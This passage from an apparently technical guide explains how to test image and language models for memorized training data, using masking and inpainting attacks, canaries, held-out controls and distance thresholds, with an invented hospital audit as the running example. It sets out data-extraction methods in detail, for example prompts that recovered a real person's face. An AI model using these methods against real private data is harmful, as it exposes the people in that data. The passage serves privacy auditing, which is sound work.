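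They also tested without prompts. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and drew about a million samples in total. The samples contained copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset. Majhi and Bagchi found no copies from a model trained on all 50,000 images, but they drew only 500 samples, and finding copies this rare takes many more.

### What newer image models copy

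Exact copying fell with version 2 of Stable Diffusion, but the cause is uncertain. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes exact copies as much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data, but it relies on a 2023 source for that claim, and the newer model in its own experiments is Stable Diffusion 2.0. Kim and No (2026) offer another explanation in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts to 77 tokens by repeating the end-of-text marker, while version 2.1 pads them differently. The marker's internal representation summarizes the whole prompt, so for known memorized prompts, version 1.4 receives more than 30 near-duplicates of that summary.

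Since version 2 changed both the training data and the text encoder, the drop alone doesn't show which change mattered. Kim and No also altered the padding in version 1.4 and suppressed much of the copying without changing the weights. Padding is therefore at least part of the cause. A model that looks safe under ordinary prompts may still hold memorized images in its weights.

When newer models still copy training material, they often copy a template, meaning a layout or product photograph that many training images share. Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion 2 on prompts known to trigger memorization. Their statistical test confirmed no copies when they compared each output only with the image paired with its prompt, but 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied some image on their list of candidates.

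Online shops are a major source of templates. Print-on-demand sites place thousands of designs on the same photograph of a shirt or a rug, and the resulting images differ enough to escape duplicate detection. *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts* (Yarkoni and Livni, 2025) used this to extract images without access to the training data. Yarkoni and Livni collected about 108 product phrases from such sites, combined them with words like "floral" or "blue", and looked for repeated layouts in the outputs. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" could produce the face of a real clothing model. They reproduced some of their version 1.4 results with Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney v6, though version 3.5 seemed much more resistant.

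A model can also copy only a small part of a training image. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that methods designed to detect exact copies miss these partial ones. This matters for redaction because the model may have memorized only the hidden region, or everything except that region.

Nobody has good overall memorization rates for the newest diffusion models. In May 2026, Kim and No wrote that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization. In November, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) still listed benchmarks for newer diffusion models as future work. The lack of published copies is therefore weak evidence that these models are safe.

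Researchers know more about image models that generate a picture token by token, as a language model generates text. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested three families of such models, all trained on the public ImageNet collection. For each model, they selected the 5,000 training images that it predicted best, supplied the first few tokens of each, and had the model generate the rest. The largest models in the three families reproduced 698, 36 and 5 training images, while the smaller versions reproduced none.

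These figures aren't comparable with the Stable Diffusion counts, because the attack starts with part of the image and uses the model itself to screen the candidates. The setting is closer to that of a real restoration, though. Copying increased with model size within each family, and many of the copied images had unusual backgrounds, which supports two of the suspected causes. Five images appeared in the results for two different families, so some images seem easier to memorize regardless of model design.

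### A sampling plan

A tester should draw four groups of items and report a separate recovery rate for each. Suppose a hospital trained an image model on 50,000 X-rays and clinical photographs. With invented sample sizes, the plan could be:

- 100 duplicated items, from the largest groups of near-duplicates
- 100 outlying items, from those farthest from their nearest neighbors
- 100 sensitive items, such as photographs with faces or X-rays with names printed on them
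- 300 random items, from the whole training set

The search for duplicates has to include templates as well as exact copies. The tester takes one item from each group of near-duplicates, so that the same memorized picture doesn't count many times, and records the size of the group. In the four-pixel example, testing all ten training images once each gives an expected recovery rate of 82%, while testing A and B once each gives 50%.

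A tester can't judge from a group's size alone whether the part they plan to hide is duplicated, because the group's members may differ in that part. For example, a hundred X-rays may share a printed border but each show a different name, so only the border is duplicated.

Outliers should have no near-duplicates in the training set, so that repetition can't explain a high memorization rate among them. Distance in an embedding such as CLIP is a convenient way to rank how unusual items are, but the ranking depends on the data that network was trained on. A network trained on web photographs may place a rare fracture close to common ones, so someone who knows the data should check the ranking.

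The sensitive group is included because restoring even one item can do serious harm, though these items may be no likelier to be memorized than others. Staff should define the category before anyone runs the model, then draw from it at random. If they pick only the items they expect to leak, the result won't apply to sensitive items in general.

The tester can estimate the restoration rate for the whole training set only from the random group. If the model restores none of that group's 300 items, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it restores fewer than about 1% of its training items under the same conditions. In a set of 50,000, that could still be almost 500 items. If the model memorized one item in 10,000, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including one, so the other groups are included to find such items.

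A tester with access to the weights can add a fifth group by using the model to screen the training set, as Kowalczuk and colleagues did, and then testing the items it predicts best. This is an efficient way to look for the worst cases, but the results can't be used to estimate a rate for any wider set of items.

A single combined rate would be misleading because it depends on how many items the tester draws from each group. Suppose the model restores 30 of the duplicated items, 5 of the outlying ones, 2 of the sensitive ones and none of the random ones. The combined rate is 37 out of 600, or about 6%. If the tester had drawn 200 duplicated items and the same model had restored 60 of them, the combined rate would be almost 10%.

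## Controls that separate memory from a good guess

If a model correctly fills in 62 of 1,000 blacked-out phone numbers, it may have memorized all of them, some of them or none. Clues in the letters and general regularities also produce correct answers, so the tester has to measure how often those succeed without memory:

excess = recovery rate where memory is possible − recovery rate where it isn't

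The two rates must come from equally difficult tasks. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that any decent English language model should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

### Guessing without the model

The easiest comparison to run uses no model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) studies attackers who know most of a person's record and use a model trained on it to infer a missing field. It compares these attacks with imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of filling in missing values from patterns in other records. The models in the study were classifiers, but the same comparison works for generative models.

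One model was trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict surgical procedures. The missing field was whether the patient was Hispanic, and about 28% of patients were. Always answering "no" was right 72% of the time, and so was imputation. Three attacks that used the model's outputs were right between 58% and 64% of the time. A fourth, which combined the outputs with imputation, reached 74%.

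Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a method identifies the less common answer, so Jayaraman and Evans also had each method pick the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic. The table gives the share of correct picks. The attacker learned the general patterns from a separate set of records, and both attacks on the model also used imputation.

| Records available to the attacker | Imputation only | With the model's outputs | With the model's weights |
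|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the three methods did about equally well. With 50, imputation did worse than picking at random, and having the weights doubled its success. A tester who compares a model with a guesser that has little data may therefore find a leak that disappears once the guesser has more. The guesser should have as much data as a real attacker could get.

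Even a real advantage over imputation may not come from memory. In each run, Jayaraman and Evans found about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed but the attack on the weights confidently identified. When they removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 were still exposed. About 11 others became exposed for the first time, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of the change.

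The model had learned population patterns that apply to a patient whether or not the patient's record was in the training data. The harm to the patient is the same, but withholding the record wouldn't prevent it. Comparing the model with imputation shows whether the model helps an attacker. To tell whether the model memorized particular records, the tester must compare records it trained on with records it didn't.

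### What an image model can restore without memory

*Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a diffusion model can restore of images it never saw in training. The paper studies differential privacy, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds random noise. In its scenario, an attacker tampers with another model's training to obtain a noisy copy of a private image, then cleans up the copy with a diffusion model trained on other images.

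The experiment covered 5,000 test images from each of three collections, at many noise levels. With little noise, the restorations were close to the originals. At a signal-to-noise setting of 20, they began to deviate but kept broad features such as a person's apparent gender. At around 5, they were still plausible images but no more similar to the originals than unrelated test images are to each other.

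Any image test can include a comparison between unrelated originals. Two chest X-rays of different patients already look alike, so a tester should measure the average similarity between such pairs before treating a similarity score as evidence of recovery.

The quality of the learned prior also matters. Schwethelm and colleagues used a model trained on general photographs to restore chest X-rays, and the model needed a clearer input to beat this baseline. A control model with a poor prior for X-rays would therefore make the tested model's ordinary skill look like memory.

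They also found that agreement among five restorations of the same noisy image was a good estimate of how close they were to the original. This estimate helps someone who doesn't have the original, but relying on it is risky with a model that memorizes. As the four-pixel example showed, such a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly because it memorized a different item.

### Matched held-out items

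Held-out items are usually the easiest control that tests for memory directly. The tester hides the same kind of content in them as in the training items, uses the same prompts and number of tries, and scores the answers by the same rule. Ideally, the developer sets the held-out items aside at random before training, so that the two groups differ only by chance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model restores 62 of 1,000 training items and 48 of 1,000 held-out items. The excess is 1.4 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of items, the 95% margin is approximately

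1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The margin of error is about 2.0 points, so the true excess could plausibly be between −0.6 and 3.4 points. The test neither shows memorization nor rules it out. With the same rates on 5,000 items in each group, the margin would fall to about 0.9 points and the range would be 0.5 to 2.3, which would be evidence of memorization.

A result of zero also has a margin of error, as in the sampling plan. If a test recovers none of 1,000 randomly chosen items, the true recovery rate could still be about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of recovering none is about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰).

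These formulas assume the items are independent. If the 1,000 letters belong to only 200 patients, a model that has memorized one patient's number may restore it in five letters. In that case, the tester should draw one letter per patient or calculate the margin by patient.

A held-out item can also have a near-duplicate in the training data, such as an appointment reminder with the same phone number. The model can then restore the number from memory, which raises the control rate and hides memorization. Nasr and colleagues had a related problem identifying which images a model had trained on. The images that were hardest to classify were all duplicates, because an identical copy could be in the training data even when the tested copy wasn't.

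*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) addresses the problem with a strict definition. A text counts as part of the training data if the two share even one run of n tokens. If n is the length of the whole text, only an exact copy counts, but if n is small, one shared phrase is enough.

Deleting the held-out items that fail such a check creates a different bias. It removes the most standard letters from the held-out set but leaves similar ones in the training set, which may then be easier to restore. It is better to find groups of related items before training and randomly assign each whole group to one of the two sets. For the hospital, this means splitting by patient and checking for numbers that several patients share.

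Letters written after the March training run are a convenient control, but they can mislead. If the hospital has since changed its letter template or opened a clinic in another city, the newer letters may be harder to restore for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Cues in the prompt

Items can also differ in how much of the answer the visible text gives away. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured this with an overlap score:

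cue = length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer / length of the answer

The cue calculation ignores capital letters and punctuation, and for phone numbers it counts only digits. Suppose a letter's hidden phone number is 0113 496 0173 and its visible text includes a fax number, 0113 496 0172. The two numbers share a run of ten digits out of eleven, so the cue is 10/11, or 0.91. If the visible text has only the Leeds area code, 0113, the cue is 4/11, or 0.36.

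Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual language models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The training data was public, so they knew which addresses and numbers were in it. They gave each model the 100 tokens before the hidden detail. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, restored 527 email addresses, or about 1% of those tried, with an average cue score of 0.90 for successes and 0.50 for failures. It restored 118 phone numbers, or 0.23%, with averages of 0.85 for successes and 0.18 for failures. Among prompts with a cue score below 0.5, recovery of both kinds of detail was close to zero.

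Other prompts gave the person's name, and sometimes one other contact detail, but not the original text. Of the 172 email addresses that the largest model restored this way, 143 were Gmail addresses, typically built from the person's name. A model can guess an address like jane.smith at gmail.com without having seen it.

The most convincing evidence comes from 16,826 held-out items whose email addresses did not appear in the training data. At every cue level, the model restored these addresses about as often as those in training items. A study that counted every correct address as a leak would have greatly overestimated memorization in these models. The result may not apply to the hospital, though, because Luo and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned models.

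A model may have memorized a phone number even when the letter contains a similar fax number, so discarding all high-cue prompts would also be a mistake. A better method is to sort the items into bands by cue and compare training items with held-out ones within each band. Recoveries with very low cues deserve individual attention. For example, the largest model restored one email address in the Belarusian data with a cue of zero.

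The score also misses clues that share no characters with the answer. The phrase "turned 60 last week" reveals a lot about a date of birth but may score zero. Someone should also read a sample of the low-cue prompts.

### The model before fine-tuning

If the developer fine-tuned an existing model, the original version can serve as a control with almost no extra work. The tester gives both versions the same items, so near-duplicates and dates can't make one version's items harder than the other's.

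However, fine-tuning also teaches general skills. A model that has trained on 40,000 discharge letters knows the hospital's layout and the usual local numbers, and this helps it with letters it has never seen. An improvement over the original model is therefore not all memory. The tester can allow for this by running both models on both groups. In the invented example, suppose that the original model restores these numbers of items:

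| | Training items (of 1,000) | Held-out items (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 62 | 48 |
| Before fine-tuning | 25 | 15 |
| Increase | 37 | 33 |

The original model does better on the training items than on the held-out ones even though it trained on neither group, so the training items may be easier. Fine-tuning added only four more recoveries among the training items than among the held-out ones. This reduces the excess attributable to training on them from 1.4 points to 0.4, and that estimate also has a margin of error.

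Subtracting the original model's score isolates what fine-tuning added, so it fails as a correction if the original model had already trained on some of the items. Discharge letters are unlikely to be in a public model's training data, but court records or news photographs may well be. If they are, the original model could restore them from memory, and the subtraction would hide that.

### A control model trained without the items

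A stronger control is a second model trained the same way, but with the tested items replaced by others of the same kind so that both models train on the same amount of data. The control model then learns the layout and general patterns but not the tested phone numbers.

Testing both models on the same items also gives a more precise result. Suppose the hospital's model restores 62 of 1,000 numbers and the control model restores 48 of the same 1,000. Both succeed on 45, so 17 are restored only by the hospital's model and 3 only by the control. If b and c are these last two numbers, the margin is

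1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The excess is again 1.4 points, but the margin of error falls from 2.0 to about 0.9 because items that both models or neither model restores no longer add to the uncertainty.

This margin doesn't cover variation between training runs. Majhi and Bagchi's repeated runs showed that two models trained on the same images can copy somewhat different ones. A good design therefore uses several models, each trained on a random half of the data, so that every item is a training item for some models and a control for the others. Nasr and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models this way. They also compared restorations of an image's masked half by models trained with and without that image.

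They also used the models to identify training images. For each image, they fitted one bell curve to its training error under the models that had trained on it and another to its error under the models that hadn't. They then checked which curve better fitted the error under a new model. At their chosen noise level, this recognized 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Yet only a small share of the dataset appeared as copies in their samples, so recognizing that a model trained on an item is much weaker evidence than restoring it.

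Cost is the main obstacle. Nasr and colleagues put the price of training one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars. Repeating a small fine-tuning run is much cheaper, so the hospital could do it. But if both models start from the same downloaded model, anything that model had memorized remains in both. Near-duplicates of the removed items cause the same problem if they stay in the control model's training data.

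### Planted canaries

A canary is an artificial item that the developer adds to the training data to measure memorization. Carlini and colleagues introduced the method with sentences such as "The random number is 281265017". Because the digits are random, a model can't predict them from general patterns. The other nine-digit numbers that the developer could have inserted serve as controls.

After training, the tester calculates how likely the model finds each possible number and ranks them, with 1 for the most likely. The canary's exposure is

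exposure = log₂(pool size) − log₂(rank)

In this example, the inserted number ranked first among a billion possibilities, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit.

Without memorization, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of at least e is about 1 in 2ᵉ, and half of all canaries have an exposure of about 1 or more. A tester who inserts many canaries has to allow for luck. If a model has memorized none of 100 canaries and the pool has about 1,000 alternatives, there is roughly a 9% chance that at least one canary ranks above all the alternatives.

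The method also works for images. Nasr and colleagues inserted pictures of random noise into an image model's training data and compared them with similar pictures that they left out. The highest possible exposure was 10, which corresponds to a pool of 1,024 pictures. Some canaries reached it after only two insertions, though more copies didn't always raise exposure. The test needed only one trained model, so canaries take less compute than a set of control models.

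A canary can have high exposure even if the model doesn't output it. For example, a code can rank first among 10,000 possible codes while the model's most likely answer is a refusal. The tester should therefore report exposure and recovery separately.

Results for canaries may also not carry over to real items. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to rewrite emails and gave each canary email a random four-digit code. The rewritten version that the model learned to produce always contained the code. When the original email also contained it, the model learned to copy it and often couldn't recall it later without seeing it, even after many repetitions. When the code was redacted from the original, the model could produce it only from memory, and later recall could become reliable.

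In one experiment, canaries that appeared only twice in the training data had exposures well above the baseline when other canaries were repeated up to 64 times. When every canary appeared only twice, exposure fell to the baseline. Timing also had a large effect. A canary seen a few times late in training could have a higher exposure than one repeated more often earlier.

The hospital's canaries should therefore resemble its real letters in format, repetition and timing. The hospital could invent patients with random phone numbers and spread their letters through the training data. If the real training examples show the phone number in both the input and the answer, the canaries should too.

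Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing each canary in three versions, with its code visible, hidden or replaced by a different code. If the model repeats the replacement, it is copying from the prompt, and if it gives the original code, it is recalling that code from training. They also trained a model without canaries as a baseline. These tests have to be planned before training, because adding canaries afterward means training the model again.

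## Masking training images and restoring them

A tester can mask part of a training image and have an image model fill it in many times. If the model memorized the image, its restorations should be closer to the original than those of a model that never trained on it. Nasr and colleagues ran the most complete published test of this kind, on small models trained on CIFAR-10.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

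As described earlier, each model had trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. The models used no captions or class labels, which left the visible pixels as the only guide to the missing ones. For each image, the researchers took these steps:

1. Hide the left half. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, so 512 are hidden and 512 stay visible.
2. Fill the hole 5,000 times with *RePaint*'s sampling loop, using new random noise each time.
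3. Score each completed picture with two models, as described below.
4. Keep the ten pictures with the best scores and measure their average distance from the original.

The score is a ratio, and lower is better:

score = tested model's loss / control model's loss

The tester measures a model's loss by adding noise to the completed picture and calculating the model's squared error in predicting that noise. Nasr and colleagues added the amount of noise used at step 100 of 1,000. The control model had not trained on the image.

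They repeated the procedure for 100 randomly chosen images, using models that had trained on each image and models that hadn't. The restorations were substantially closer to the originals when the model had trained on the image. In the examples they show, a bird and a cat, the best-scoring restoration resembled the original only when the model had trained on it. They report distances instead of a recovery rate, so we can't tell how many of the 100 images would count as restored under a strict criterion.

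The original image is used only in the last step. An attacker with a redacted copy, the tested model's weights and a suitable control model could therefore pick the same ten pictures without the original.

### Why the control model's loss helps

Any competent model predicts noise well on a smooth, simple picture, whether or not it trained on that picture. A low loss can therefore mean that a picture is easy, not that the model remembers it. In this invented example, the tester hides the middle of a photograph of a bird in the sky:

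| Completed picture | Tested model's loss | Control model's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sky | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| The original bird | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.60 |

The tested model's loss alone favors the empty sky, but the ratio favors the bird because the tested model's loss on it is much lower than the control model's.

Nasr and colleagues show this effect in a harder version of the test, which hides the central 60% of the picture's pixels. If the hole is square, the visible frame is less than four pixels wide. For a bird in the training data, the tested model's loss was only weakly related to how close each of the 5,000 restorations came to the original. Dividing that loss by the control loss strengthened the relationship, and the eight best-scoring pictures looked more like the bird.

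The attack failed when the bird had not been in the training data, and dividing by the control loss barely strengthened the relationship. The researchers conclude that the earlier success came from memorization rather than general skill. The comparison supports this well because the hole and the visible pixels were the same in both cases, but the detailed plots cover only one image.

The amount of added noise also matters, because the prediction is easy for any picture with very little noise and hard for every picture with too much. In related tests of whether an image had been in the training data, steps 50 to 300 worked best. The useful range may differ for other models, so a tester should find it using images that aren't part of the final test.

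A single loss measurement also depends on the random noise drawn. Nasr and colleagues reduced this variation by averaging over several draws and over mirrored copies of the image. This raised the share of training images they recognized from 7% to 44%, with 0.1% of images from outside the training data wrongly flagged in both cases. Averaging should also make the scores of restorations more reliable.

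### Evidence from larger models

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and models often train on each one many times. OpenAI's CIFAR-10 model, for example, processed 64 million training examples, or each image about 1,280 times. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images usually makes far fewer passes over each one, so it may be able to restore much less.

Nobody appears to have published a full repetition of the experiment on a large pretrained text-to-image model. The main obstacle is the cost of training a control model. Each of the closest studies leaves out part of the design.

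In *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024) heavily masked images from LAION, a public collection of web images. They restored them with the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the Stable Diffusion models discussed earlier. The results closely matched the originals. The researchers also faithfully restored extremely noisy versions of LAION images.

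The researchers consider this strong evidence that the model memorized these images. The results are suggestive, but Stable Diffusion XL's developer hasn't disclosed the training data, so the researchers had no confirmed training images or confirmed held-out images. A few striking examples also aren't enough to estimate a recovery rate.

Wu, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *CGI-DM*, had held-out images because they fine-tuned the models themselves. In one set of experiments, for each of 20 artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten paintings and held out another ten. In another, they used photographs of 30 objects. They tried several ways to tell training images from held-out ones, including hiding the right half of each image and inpainting that half 100 times.

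They measured success by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training image gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen held-out one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges below cover three fine-tuning methods, two kinds of image and two similarity measures:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Inpaint the hidden half | 0.59–0.82 |
| Add noise to the whole image and regenerate it | 0.68–0.94 |
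| Contrast the fine-tuned model with the original | 0.81–0.99 |

The last method, which is their own, starts from the partly hidden image and changes its pixels in small steps. Each step aims to increase this difference:

original model's noise-prediction error − fine-tuned model's noise-prediction error

After 1,000 steps, the picture has moved toward content that the fine-tuned model handles better than the original model does. This method uses the comparison between the two models to shape the picture itself, whereas the CIFAR-10 score, which also compares two models, is only used to choose among finished pictures.

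The weak inpainting result shows that a tester who runs an ordinary inpainting tool a few times could miss a lot of memorization. The full CIFAR-10 test might still work on these models, since Wu and colleagues made 100 attempts per image instead of 5,000 and didn't use a loss ratio to choose among them.

Loss-based scores may also work less well on large pretrained models. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.66 for recognizing training images of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the baseline methods, including some based on denoising, did worse. The signal is much stronger for images that the model copies. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC above 0.999 for detecting memorized outputs of the same model from the size of the changes between sampling steps.

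### Choosing what to hide

The masked area should match the redaction being tested. If a hospital plans to black out the names printed on X-rays, the tester should mask the names. Masking half of each X-ray would mostly measure how well the model reconstructs ribs.

If the hole is small, the surrounding pixels may determine what belongs in it, so the model does well on both training and held-out images. If it is large, the visible part may fit many training images, and the model may fill in the wrong one. It is therefore useful to test the actual redaction first, then a smaller and a larger hole in the same place.

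The pattern of missing pixels can matter as much as their number. Wu and colleagues used their contrast method to compare several patterns on paintings by five artists. DINO, like CLIP, is a network that gives similar pictures similar numerical representations.

| Content removed | AUC with CLIP | AUC with DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail, by blurring | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The right half | 0.76 | 0.75 |
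| Half the area, in small squares | 0.97 | 0.98–1.00 |

The squares were two, four or eight pixels wide, and the size made little difference. Every part of the image kept some visible detail, which seems to have helped the method recover the training image. Masking with small squares is therefore a good way to screen for images that the model trained on, but a poor test of whether it can restore a face under a solid black box, where no original pixels remain.

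Blur needs a separate test because it leaves rough colors and shapes throughout the image. Publishers often blur or pixelate faces instead of covering them. In those cases, the tester should damage the training images in the same way and use the restoration method for blurred images described earlier. The two similarity measures disagree most about blur, so a conclusion based on only one would be unreliable.

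The mask's position can also affect the result. Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) covered different parts of faces to test whether a photograph had been in the training data (*Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*). The test worked best when they covered the eyes and less well with the mouth covered. A tester should therefore cover the same features in training and held-out faces.

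### A border that no model can guess

Even when the tester chooses the masked region carefully, the visible part usually gives some information about what is missing. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SolidMark*, point out that the amount of information varies from image to image. A model may restore a simple picture it never saw more accurately than a complicated one it memorized.

They avoid the problem by adding a gray border of a random shade to each training image. After training, the tester shows the model the image without its border and asks it to draw one. The average shade of the drawn border is the model's answer. The image's content gives no clue to the original shade, so a model that hasn't memorized the image can match it only by chance.

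Suppose shades run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and each is equally likely. A randomly chosen border shade would then fall within 0.01 of the right one about 2% of the time. If the model comes that close in 15 of 20 attempts, chance is not a plausible explanation.

The border works like a canary attached to a real image, so the developer has to add it before training. Kriplani and colleagues warn that heavy duplication causes problems, presumably because copies of one image can have borders of different shades. The test measures whether the model links an image to its border. It doesn't show directly whether the model can restore a face inside the image, so it complements the masking test but can't replace it.

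### Captions and their substitutes

A text-to-image model uses the caption as well as the visible pixels. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that memorized captions steer the model toward the memorized image regardless of the starting noise. Testing with the exact training caption is therefore close to a worst case and may take fewer attempts. However, even captions known to be memorized don't always produce a copy.

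An attacker may not know the caption, so the tester should also try an ordinary description and an empty caption. A caption can also reveal the hidden content. If it names a famous person, for example, the model can draw that person's face without having memorized the photograph. Held-out images therefore need captions as detailed as those of the training images.

Some models take no captions at all. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SIDE*, create a substitute, which they call a surrogate condition:

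1. Generate a large number of pictures with the model.
2. Sort them into 100 groups of similar pictures and discard the groups whose members are too different.
3. Add noise to the pictures and train a second network to recognize which group each one belongs to.
4. Generate new pictures, using the second network at every step to steer them toward a chosen group.

The method needs no training images. It works because repeated copies of an image form a tight group of similar pictures, and steering the model toward that group makes further copies more likely. For large models, Chen and colleagues instead fine-tune small adapters on the grouped pictures. A tester who does this has to report that the model was changed.

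On CIFAR-10, 2.6% of the steered pictures reached the highest of three levels of similarity to a training image, compared with 0.5% without steering. For a model trained on 25,000 celebrity faces, the share at the lowest level rose from 5.0% to 20.5%, but only 0.03% of the steered faces reached the highest. Most of the face model's gain was in loose resemblance, which for faces is weak evidence of copying.

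Chen and colleagues generated whole images rather than filling in masked regions. In a masking test, the visible pixels already steer the model toward a particular image, so a surrogate condition should help most when little of the image is visible. A tester who adds a surrogate condition has to use it on held-out images too.

### How many attempts to make

More tries let the test find rarer restorations. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, 100 tries give a 95% chance of seeing a correct restoration if the success rate is at least about 3% per try. With 5,000 tries, a rate of about 0.06% is enough.

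More tries also produce more lucky guesses, so held-out images need the same number. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about counts of copied images. If p_i is the chance that a single output copies training image i, the expected number of different images copied in N outputs is

Σ_i (1 − (1 − p_i)^N)

This grows with N, though not in proportion, so counts from tests of different sizes aren't comparable.

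The tester also has to decide which attempt to count. Wu and colleagues kept the result most similar to the original, which shows whether the model can produce the image at all. An attacker without the original can't choose this way. Nasr and colleagues chose by the loss ratio, which is closer to what an attacker could do. Reporting the results of both methods distinguishes a model that never restores an image from one that restores it among thousands of wrong answers.

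The CIFAR-10 design requires a lot of computation. Making 5,000 attempts on each of 100 images under two conditions takes a million inpaintings. *RePaint*'s recommended settings use about 2,500 denoising steps per inpainting, or 2.5 billion network runs in all. A 512 × 512 image has 256 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, although models such as Stable Diffusion reduce the computation by processing a compressed version.

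To save compute, a tester can make 100 attempts on every image and continue to 5,000 only for images whose best loss ratio passes a limit set in advance. The same rule must apply to the held-out images, because otherwise the training images would get more chances to succeed.

### Distance measures and their traps

The simplest measure of a restoration is the root-mean-square pixel distance introduced earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, Nasr and colleagues report that saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. In their tests of Stable Diffusion, they counted a picture as a copy if its distance from the training image was at most 0.15.

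That limit doesn't work for a masking test if the tester measures the whole photograph, because the visible pixels match automatically and dilute the error. Suppose the hidden face fills 5% of the photograph and the restored face is at a distance of 0.3 from the original. The distance over the whole photograph is then 0.3 × √0.05, or about 0.07, which is low enough to look like a copy. The tester should measure only the hidden pixels.

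Even then, plain areas cause false matches. When Nasr and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 outputs with the training set, nearly all the matches below 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes. One blue sky is close to every other blue sky. They therefore adjusted the distance to take account of how crowded the neighborhood is:

adjusted distance = d / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest training images)

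Here d is the distance between the output and the training image. If a generated sky is 0.06 from its nearest training image and about 0.06 from 50 others, its adjusted distance is 2. If another picture is 0.07 from one training image but its average distance from its 50 nearest is 0.2, its adjusted distance is 0.7. The second picture is more likely to be a copy, although its unadjusted distance is larger. In a masking test, the tester can make the same adjustment by comparing the restored region with the same region of other training images.

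The adjustment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kriplani and colleagues applied it to 5,000 pictures from a CIFAR-10 model, and the ten with the lowest distances were still mostly blurry pictures of nearly one color. A person should look at apparent recoveries before counting them.

Gray or white backgrounds cause a similar problem in larger pictures. Nasr and colleagues divided each 512 × 512 image into 16 square tiles and used the largest distance between matching tiles. For example, two product photographs with identical backgrounds in 12 tiles and a distance of 0.3 in each of the other four would have an overall distance of 0.15 but a tile distance of 0.3.

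Pixel measures also miss copies that the model has slightly shifted, cropped or distorted. To detect these, researchers often convert each image into a list of numbers with SSCD, a copy-detection network, and compare the lists. This weakness of pixel measures matters less in a masking test than in free generation, because the visible pixels determine most of the layout.

Kriplani and colleagues advise using SSCD only on collections that resemble its training data, such as general web photographs. X-rays are very different, so the hospital would need to check that SSCD can recognize altered copies of its X-rays before relying on it.

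### Setting a threshold

A measure can rank pictures well and still give bad results with the wrong threshold. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* tested how well SSCD separated partial copies from non-copies in 1,500 hand-labeled Stable Diffusion 1.4 outputs. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the non-copies, SSCD caught 99% of the partial copies. But with a threshold taken from earlier work, it classified only 66% of the pictures correctly.

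A tester can set the threshold with held-out images instead. Suppose the hospital has 600 of them. It could use 300 to find the distance at which 1% of restorations would count as recovered, then apply that threshold to the other 300 and to 300 training images. If it counts 4 recoveries among the held-out images and 21 among the training images, the rates are 1.3% and 7%. The hospital needs the second set of held-out images because it chose the threshold to give the first set a rate of 1%.

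Results at several thresholds are more informative than one summary score. Some studies report the 95th percentile of similarity, the score that only the top 5% of outputs exceed. If 4% of outputs are exact copies and a safeguard removes them all, that score may not change. The highest score is too sensitive, because one unusual output can determine it.

### Templates and partial copies

When a model copies a template, such as a shop's photograph of a furnished room, it may vary a detail like the color of the carpet. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, detected such copies by searching the training data for the pictures most similar to each output and then ignoring the regions that vary.

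If m is 1 in the shared region and 0 elsewhere, the distance is

‖m · (training image − output)‖²

and the search keeps the smallest value over the retrieved images and several outputs. The table shows some of the copies Webster found:

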